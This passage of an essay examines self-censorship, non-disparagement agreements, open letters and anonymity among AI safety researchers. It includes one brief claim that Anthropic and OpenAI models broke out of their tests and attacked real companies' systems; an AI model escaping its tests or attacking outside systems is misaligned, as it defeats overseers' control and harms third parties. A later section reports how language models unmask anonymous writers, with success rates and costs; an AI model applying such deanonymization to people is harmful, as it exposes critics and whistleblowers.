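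Friendship is harder to classify as a cause of self-censorship. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* suggests that researchers treat AI companies leniently because they know many of the employees and regard them as competent and well-meaning. If so, some of them are not suppressing criticism, because knowing the staff has made them less critical. Brangus thought that Anthropic's employees faced a stronger version of this. Many have valuable shares and close friends at the company, and Brangus had the impression that colleagues frowned on extreme criticism of it. An employee in that position could hide her doubts or gradually lose them, much as in the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, where private views drift towards public behaviour.

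In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) warned that the expected wealth of Anthropic's staff was pulling the movement towards power. Forum users then argued about how often money and status change people's minds. Ben West knew of few convincing examples. In his experience, people who moved from safety work to making AI more capable had usually held unusual opinions from the start. Another commenter replied that intelligent people who had been corrupted would also have thoughtful reasons, so having good reasons could not rule out corruption.

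Rowe published his 2026 post because he regretted withholding an earlier one. About six months before FTX collapsed, he had drafted a post about a political campaign that effective altruists supported. He thought the campaign was badly thought out and a danger to the movement's reputation. The draft shows that worries about the movement's conduct in the FTX era could go unpublished even after someone had written them down. It isn't a clear case of self-censorship, because Rowe did not explain whether he had feared a reaction or had merely been unsure. His 2026 post received 414 karma, and several readers said they felt the same way.

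Researchers' silence about AI companies misleads people about what researchers as a group think, mainly because readers take it as approval. Brangus had friends who complained that if they did not criticise someone in AI safety, many people assumed they were huge fans. Readers also took praise for one good decision as praise for the whole company. Anthropic could therefore appear to have much more support among researchers than it has.

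### What employees say in public

Some employees speak very openly about the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research into training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and published his reasons. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that Anthropic had until then seen few public resignations of this kind, while OpenAI had faced several. The difference could mean that Anthropic gave its staff less to complain about, or that its critics were more reluctant to speak.

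Two senior employees who remained at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks added that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones.

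These statements are strong evidence that Anthropic's safety leaders can describe the risk without softening it. They are weaker evidence that those leaders can criticize the company, because both men discussed the danger, the pressure to race and the lack of a solution rather than arguing that Anthropic should not exist or that a named executive made a bad decision. Both were also senior and may be freer to speak than a new employee with the same opinion, as Loury's theory would predict.

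### Silence required by contract

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left without signing and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

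Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise had been mutual.

Someone who keeps quiet because of such an agreement is not necessarily censoring herself, since her promise would bind her even if no one could trace her words to her. Her former employer set the limit in advance, so she does not have to guess how anyone will react. But if she would gladly break the agreement in secret, she is silent for fear of losing her shares, which is close to ordinary self-censorship.

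The effect on everyone else is the same or worse. Suppose 20 researchers leave a company, 12 of them have serious criticisms, and 10 of those 12 sign the agreement. The public hears from two critics and may conclude that the other 18 had no serious criticisms. If people knew about the agreement, they could disregard the silence of anyone who might have signed it. OpenAI banned signers from mentioning the agreement, which prevented people from making that correction.

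In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. They evidently did not think the company's policy change the month before had made it safe to give their names, though they may have been overcautious.

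Employers can also limit what their current researchers publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, said in October 2024 that he was leaving partly because the constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He thought some constraints were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own policies. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there, according to a WIRED report that December. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Cunningham studied the economy, but the same kind of review can apply to research on extinction risk.

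A researcher censors herself if she abandons a topic because she expects her manager to block the paper, but not if she writes the paper and the manager blocks it. When she abandons the topic, the company's records will show no refusal. Companies have other reasons to keep safety work internal. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions the time it takes to prepare a paper, the danger that someone will misuse a method, and the risk that published tests will end up in future models' training data. A commenter on the same post guessed that lawyers and publicists would more readily approve sharing research on extinction risk with other companies than with the public.

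"A Right to Warn" pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks it described were not yet regulated. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

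The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and appropriate people inside the company, but not an essay on LessWrong or an interview with a journalist. An engineer who thinks her employer is reckless, but cannot point to a specific danger, gets little protection from it. Even a perfect whistleblower law would do more to inform regulators than to correct researchers' beliefs about what their colleagues think, because most protected reports are confidential.

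### When slowing down became a respectable opinion

Calls to slow AI development were unusual in these circles in 2022. That December, Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had given the idea surprisingly little serious thought and had often dismissed it as infeasible. An engineer who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab recalled in 2022 that even mentioning the dangers of AGI over lunch was a faux pas there. The engineer said colleagues found the subject distracting, took it as an insult to their work and associated it with the wrong sort of people.

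By their own account, the same engineer then self-censored on LessWrong, withholding an unpopular idea because they did not have enough standing there to risk it. In a later comment, the engineer gave a different reason, that a badly expressed version of the idea could do harm.

By 2023 the subject was no longer taboo. In March thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for a complete shutdown. But in October Leahy and Alfour could still name only Yudkowsky and Soares as clear and consistent public advocates of a stop. The researcher who wrote about companies' influence in 2024 said that core effective altruists had labelled groups that favoured public campaigning "unilateralist", "not serious" and "untrustworthy". The creator of AI Lab Watch thought that Conjecture, at least,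 had earned some of this criticism by its conduct. Both could be right, since people can easily use a group's bad conduct as a reason to reject its opinions too.

Calling for a stop was therefore not "unsayable" in 2023, but people who did so might lose some credibility with the organisations that had the most money and influence. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers in early 2024 also showed considerable private sympathy for slowing down.

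In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the chief executives of several leading companies called for a slowdown after Coxon resigned in September. A junior researcher who told colleagues she favored a slowdown would then have been agreeing with some of the most powerful people in her field.

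The order of events in September resembles Granovetter's model, in which one person's decision to speak persuades the next. Coxon posted first, Hubinger and Marks responded, and the executives followed. But everyone may have become more willing to speak at the same time. In the preceding months, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their tests and attacked real companies' systems, which gave people a new reason to worry and made it more acceptable to say so.

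The coordinated slowdown that had become respectable to support was also milder than what Leahy and Alfour wanted in 2023, because it leaves each company free to continue until its rivals agree. On 28 August, less than two weeks before Coxon's post, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

Some people have since adopted harsher opinions. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter wanted the public to shame and ostracise everyone who works on AGI, including those in safety jobs at the companies. Another believed that most employees of the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but did not want to call them evil. The reason he gave was that an apology would not undo the harm if he turned out to be wrong about someone, not that he feared for his own career.

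## Ways to bring private views into the open

A researcher who has doubts about her field but calls it promising at lunch might speak up if she learned that half the table shared them. Knowing this would not help much if she is keeping quiet because she is worried about her grant. If everyone already knows about the doubts but nobody wants to be the first to voice them in public, a survey or reassurance from a funder may not be enough.

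### Telling a group what it thinks

When members misjudge each other's views, the obvious remedy is to publish figures on what they actually think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* quotes a case from Katz and Schanck (1938). Supporters of Prohibition tried to stop straw polls about it, and even politicians came to believe that nearly everyone favoured the ban. Katz and Schanck wrote that when someone measured opinion, Prohibition "collapsed like a punctured balloon". The polls probably weren't the only cause, since the Depression had also made governments keen to tax alcohol again.

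Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested the idea with an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. The great majority of the young married men they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many others like them agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants in Riyadh the actual level of support. These men were more likely than the rest to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

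Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, this is good evidence that misjudging each other's views had been holding some of the men back. But a man could sign up his wife without telling anyone his opinion, whereas an effective altruist who learns that others share her doubts still has to voice them in front of people who can affect her career.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had one group of new students discuss drinking on campus and how students misjudge each other's comfort with it. A second group discussed making their own decisions about alcohol. Months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. The difference was largest among students most open to social influence, which suggests that the discussion had weakened the norm's effect on them. However, the students reported their own drinking, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers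 wanted.

Miller thinks the discussions had an advantage over a statistic alone. Students who see heavy drinking every weekend have to discount what they see to accept that most of their peers dislike it, which is easier if someone explains how they were misled. Even people who accept the true figure usually stay partly anchored to their first guess. A survey of AI safety researchers might therefore persuade more readers if it explained which colleagues researchers hear from most and why those colleagues are unusual.

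Correcting a misperception may also change speech less than other behaviour. In a 2005 study that Miller describes, Chernoff and Davison corrected college students' beliefs about how many of their peers took sexual risks. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported using condoms more, but neither group reported more conversations with partners about safe sex, although the students had set themselves that goal too. Miller attributes this to the conversations still being uncomfortable. He also points out that even when you learn that most people agree with you, someone who disagrees could still rebuke you. A grantee could still face a rebuke from a reviewer, for example.

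The published figures also have to be accurate. If doubters are twice as common among a survey's respondents as in the movement, publishing the results will replace one misperception with another, and readers who spot the problem may distrust the next survey. Even accurate figures will not always encourage dissenters. A member who believes that 40% of the movement secretly agrees with her may learn that only 10% does, which might make her feel less able to speak.

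### Why more conversation may not help

Talking to more colleagues is a poor substitute for a survey when people hide their doubts. Suppose that 60% of a community doubts its strategy, but only one doubter in six admits it in conversation. A newcomer who talks to ten people will hear doubts from about one of them, and if she talks to a hundred, she will hear doubts from about ten. Either way, she would estimate that 10% of the community has doubts, and she would be more confident in that figure after a hundred conversations.

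If she had instead formed her impression from a few prolific forum writers, and people were honest in person, about 60 of the hundred would tell her their doubts. Miller compares a community that hides its doubts to "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which meeting more of the emperor's subjects would only have strengthened the illusion.

People may eventually say what they think without any intervention, even where more meetings do not help. Miller cites a Swiss study that found pluralistic ignorance about parenting by female couples, a newly controversial subject, but not about working mothers, an older controversy.

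### How well anonymity holds

Anonymity is the most common protection for people who fear the consequences of speaking. It has become less reliable because software can now match an anonymous text to its author.

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can link two accounts through habits such as a writer's choice of common words. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and longtime effective altruist, tried it on LessWrong and the EA Forum. In *Linking Alt Accounts* (2023), he reported that after training on half of the data, his tool could consistently link accounts in the other half. It also identified at least one secret account he already knew about. He did not publish the code or a success rate, so nobody else can tell how often the tool was wrong.

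Some readers asked Kaufman to publish the list of linked accounts, since they saw no reason to protect people who were being sneaky. He refused, and in *Good Reasons for Alts* (2024) he condemned using extra accounts to fake support for an idea but defended their use by people who know about harm and have been threatened into silence.

By 2026, identifying an author from their writing no longer required special software. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her as the author of unpublished writing, including text from her high school years and from genres she had never published in, according to her article *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. SFist (2026) reported that a friend repeated the test on another computer and got the same answer, so it is unlikely that the model was reading her account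 details.

Piper has published a great deal, and models have had mixed success identifying less prominent writers. One prolific blogger found that models from three companies recognised him as the writer of three recent paragraphs, but not of his college application drafts from 2003. A LessWrong user who was not especially well known there gave a model a complete unpublished draft, internet access and a hint about where the author posted, and it still could not name him. Recognition from style alone is therefore mainly a danger to people with a large body of public writing, who are often the established members who risk the least by signing their names.

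Junior writers are more likely to be identified by what they disclose. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their real identities. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

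Most burner accounts would be harder to identify. People who link a forum account to their professional profile are probably less careful about privacy than someone hiding from an employer, and their accounts contain years of comments. Lermen and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of material by splitting Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles per user and trying to match them. With the method set so that 90% of its guesses were right, it matched 3% of users whose profiles shared one film and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. A burner account with a single short post is more like the profiles that shared one film.

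Anonymous critics may be easier to identify in a small community. Only about 1,800 people both read the EA Forum regularly and wrote something there in 2025, so anyone trying to unmask a critic would start with a short list. A method for matching Hacker News accounts to professional profiles worked better with fewer candidates, finding 68% of its targets among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, at the same 90% accuracy. Readers inside the community may also recognise an episode that would mean nothing to a stranger.

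False matches can harm people who have never written anonymously. If one guess in ten is wrong, a manager who used such a tool to identify ten critics would accuse about one innocent employee, who would struggle to prove she hadn't written the post. The error rate would be higher if many of the real authors were missing from the manager's list.

Kaufman suggested that anonymous writers have a language model change their style. This would help against stylometry, but it would not remove the biographical details that Lermen and colleagues' method mostly relies on. A grantee who leaves out her office, project and the date of the incident is safer, but readers have less to check. Old posts are also at risk. Someone who took reasonable precautions in January 2023 could not have tested them against the models of 2026, and her post may still be online.

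### Letting someone else vouch

A trusted intermediary can know who the critics are without telling everyone else. In a 2023 forum debate about burner accounts, one user argued that anonymous accusations win sympathy but seldom change anything, whereas private reports to trusted people had often got results. Another thought an anonymous post could prompt action. For example, an employee might know about a leader's misconduct while two other people have each seen something odd and dismissed it as a one-off. The employee's anonymous post might lead the other two to come forward, and a respected colleague might then investigate.

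When the first user asked for real examples, someone mentioned a man whom a rationality training organisation had defended until accounts of his behaviour appeared online. The first user replied that insiders had known who wrote the accounts, and doubted that the accounts would have worked if they hadn't. The case therefore supports keeping writers' names from the public but letting a few trusted people know them.

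Private reports work for misconduct because the person who receives them may be able to act on them, but they help much less with hidden disagreement. If forty grantees each tell a trusted intermediary that they doubt their field's strategy, each will still think they are alone unless the intermediary publishes something. If the intermediary checked their identities and published a statement that forty current grantees held this view, each would learn that others shared their doubts. Readers would also know that the forty were separate people, which burner accounts cannot show.

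CEA's community health team, which handles conflicts between people, could act as an intermediary, but a critic of CEA or its funders might not want to confide in CEA's staff. Someone outside the movement would have less of a conflict of interest but would find it harder to tell a serious critique from a confused one.

### Signals from funders, and paid criticism

Funders can reduce the fear directly by sending the costly signals that the reformers of 2023 wanted, which are harder to fake than promises. Suppose again that a grantee thinks there is a 20% chance that her funder is vindictive. If 60% of tolerant funders would renew a prominent critic's grant and only 10% of vindictive ones would, seeing her funder do so should lower her estimate to 4%, compared with 19% after a promise.

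Renewing a critic's grant can encourage other grantees to speak openly only if they hear about the renewal and know that the person was a critic. A funder could tolerate one famous critic for show, so renewing the grants of several lesser-known critics would be more convincing.

Paying for criticism addresses both the fear of criticising and the weeks of unpaid work it takes. In 2022 a contest offered $100,000 in prizes for critiques of effective altruism, including "red teaming", which means deliberately looking for weaknesses in a plan. The money gave people an incentive to do the work, and the contest made criticism look like a contribution rather than disloyalty.

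Critics complained that the contest rewarded safe criticism. One of the top prizes went to a detailed review of the model GiveWell uses to estimate how cost-effective charities are, while an essay that warned about cryptocurrency billionaires won nothing. The review could have been the more useful entry, since a better model can redirect a lot of money. But it assumed that charities should be compared by such estimates, so an effective altruist could accept every correction without questioning the movement's aims.

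The complaint points to a weakness in any contest judged by insiders. If an entrant's mild critique has a 5% chance of winning $10,000, it is worth $500 to her on average. If she thinks the judges are five times less likely to reward an attack on the movement's basic assumptions, writing one is worth only $100 to her. She has a reason to write the milder critique even if the judges are fair, because her choice depends on how she expects them to judge.

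Funders could avoid this by paying critics a fixed fee whatever they conclude, although they would still have to choose whom to pay. They could also award prizes years later to people whose unpopular criticisms turned out to be right. The warning about cryptocurrency money would be an obvious candidate. A late prize would show that the community values such criticism, but it would not support critics financially while they were working on it.

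### Should people simply speak?

A developer who had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong was surprised by how often people there told him they were withholding criticism. In a post in early 2023, he accepted that fear of speaking up was common but thought acting on it was harmful. He believed people overestimated both the chance of losing funding and the size of the loss, and underestimated how much their silence harmed the community's understanding.

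He went further and argued that people should speak even if they lose funding for it. In his view, nobody gets better results in the long run by faking beliefs to get money from an intolerant funder. And if a funder punishes an accurate critic, others can respond only if they have seen both the criticism and the loss of funding.

The second argument is a good one, because a community that never sees a signed critique cannot learn how its funders treat critics. But if a critic lost one grant, that would rarely show whether the criticism was the reason, since funders reject most applicants and seldom explain why.

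The developer admitted that he was in a good position to be brave. He was an experienced software engineer who could return to industry, and he had friends and family in Los Angeles who would have welcomed him back. A researcher with four months of funding left, or a visa that depends on her job, could lose far more by following the same advice.

A reader who had once dismissed such fears as social anxiety replied that a central longtermist organisation had immediately rejected her application because she did not believe in longtermism. She had argued against it in an essay that the *EA Handbook* now features as its critical piece on the subject. She thought the organisation had been kind and was glad it had told her why, but she now believed that the people who worried about losing opportunities had been more right than she had thought. The rejection was probably not retaliation, since an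 employer may reasonably want staff who believe in its mission, but an applicant who had kept her doubts to herself might have got further.

In the burner-account debate, another user made the economic objection that the person who comes forward suffers the consequences while everyone shares the benefit. Calling on people to be brave does not change this. The developer partly agreed, since he wanted the community to support critics who suffered for careful work, but he wasn't sure how.

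One option is to insure critics against losing their funding. Suppose that 100 grantees each publish a signed critique, that each has a 1% chance of losing a $60,000 grant because of it, and that each critique is worth $10,000 to the community on average. The critiques are worth $1 million in total, and compensating the one critic expected to lose a grant would cost $60,000. But that critic would be hard to identify. If 20 of the others would have failed to get their grants renewed anyway, a fund that compensated everyone who lost a grant would pay out $1.26 million, more than the critiques were worth. Paying each of the 21 a smaller sum of $15,000 to tide them over would cost $315,000.

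### Pledging to speak together

A conditional pledge lets people state a view publicly without anyone having to go first. Each person promises to sign a public statement if enough others do, and the organiser keeps the names secret until enough people have pledged.

In Granovetter's model, 100 people who all opposed a strategy could stay silent because the person who would have spoken second was waiting for two others to speak. A conditional pledge can solve this problem. If the organiser sets the target at 50 signatures, the first 50 dissenters in the chain can all sign, because each needs at most 49 others to join them. The organiser then publishes their names together, and the remaining 50 people follow one by one. In this example any target of three or more would work, but a target of two would fail, because only one person is willing to speak with fewer than two others.

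Real organisers do not know people's thresholds. If they set the target too low, the published list may look weak and expose the people on it. If they set it too high, the pledge fails and the signers may never learn how close they came. Signers also have to trust the organiser completely, because a leaked list of people willing to criticise a funder would be the blacklist they fear.

An open letter has some of these advantages when its organisers gather names before publishing it. It can also create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who reads a survey result alone might wonder whether her colleagues have seen it or believe it. If forty researchers sign a letter, they all know that the others have taken the same public position, and none has to explain why she raised the subject.

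In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains in its introduction that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to overcome this and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. According to the group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who ran two of the companies building the technology.

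After that, a researcher who mentioned extinction could point out that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done the same. But the sentence proposed no policy, so it could not show who wanted to stop, who wanted regulation and who wanted to continue carefully. Five months later, Leahy and Alfour were still complaining that researchers hid their support for a stop.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

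The letter had 1,134 signatures by the evening of its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 five days later (Willison, 2026). Since about 86% of those signers had joined on the first day, the organisers had probably collected most of the names in advance, so the early signers did not have to take a public position alone. The slower growth afterwards suggests that the letter mostly displayed existing support rather than setting off a cascade of new signers, though the organisers may have stopped recruiting.

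### What a signature reveals

People may sign an open letter to please a boss, or refuse to sign one they agree with. The share of staff who sign is some evidence of which is more likely.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, 747 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). By contrast, about 4% of staff across three companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That count uses approximate staff numbers from LinkedIn.

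| Letter and company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the board, OpenAI, 2023 | 747 | 770 | 97% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic, 2026 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI, 2026 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, Google, 2026 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter, so the 23 who didn't were conspicuous. If Altman returned, as he soon did, he could easily work out who they were. Wccftech relayed a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff and others described pressure to sign. Forum users suggested other motives for signing, including affection for Altman and a planned share sale that would have made many employees rich. The letter showed that the staff could act together, but it was a poor measure of how many privately thought the board was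 wrong.

Few people at OpenAI would have stood out by not signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Pressure may have been greater at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed. Anthropic also had the highest share of signers, but about nine in ten of its employees did not sign, so the pressure cannot have been overwhelming. But signing took little courage, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Employees took more of a risk with "We Will Not Be Divided", in which nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI staff urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

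The wording of a letter also limits what a signature can reveal. Mowshowitz thought that *Pacing the Frontier* was deliberately ambiguous about the dangers to attract more signers, and he approved of the compromise. Nate Soares complained of "softpedaling", because "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. But one signer at OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Such comments reveal more about private views than the list of names does.

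A letter can even create a new misperception. One Google DeepMind researcher who signed was glad that its message was "consensus across labs". He may have been right, but signatures from 4% of the staff could not show that, because the other 96% included people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign and people who never heard about the letter.

Organisers can at least try not to make the pressure worse. The organisers of an earlier pledge, in which technology workers promised not to help the US government abuse human rights, warned that signers could lose their jobs or face harassment. They also asked supporters, in neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*, not to pressure anyone to sign, because each person knew best whether they could take the risk.

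An anonymous poll of the same employees on the same text would better distinguish belief from pressure. If 60% agreed in private and 4% signed, many supporters would have declined to sign, and the organisers could ask them why. If 97% signed and only 70% agreed in private, at least 27% of the staff would have signed something they did not believe.
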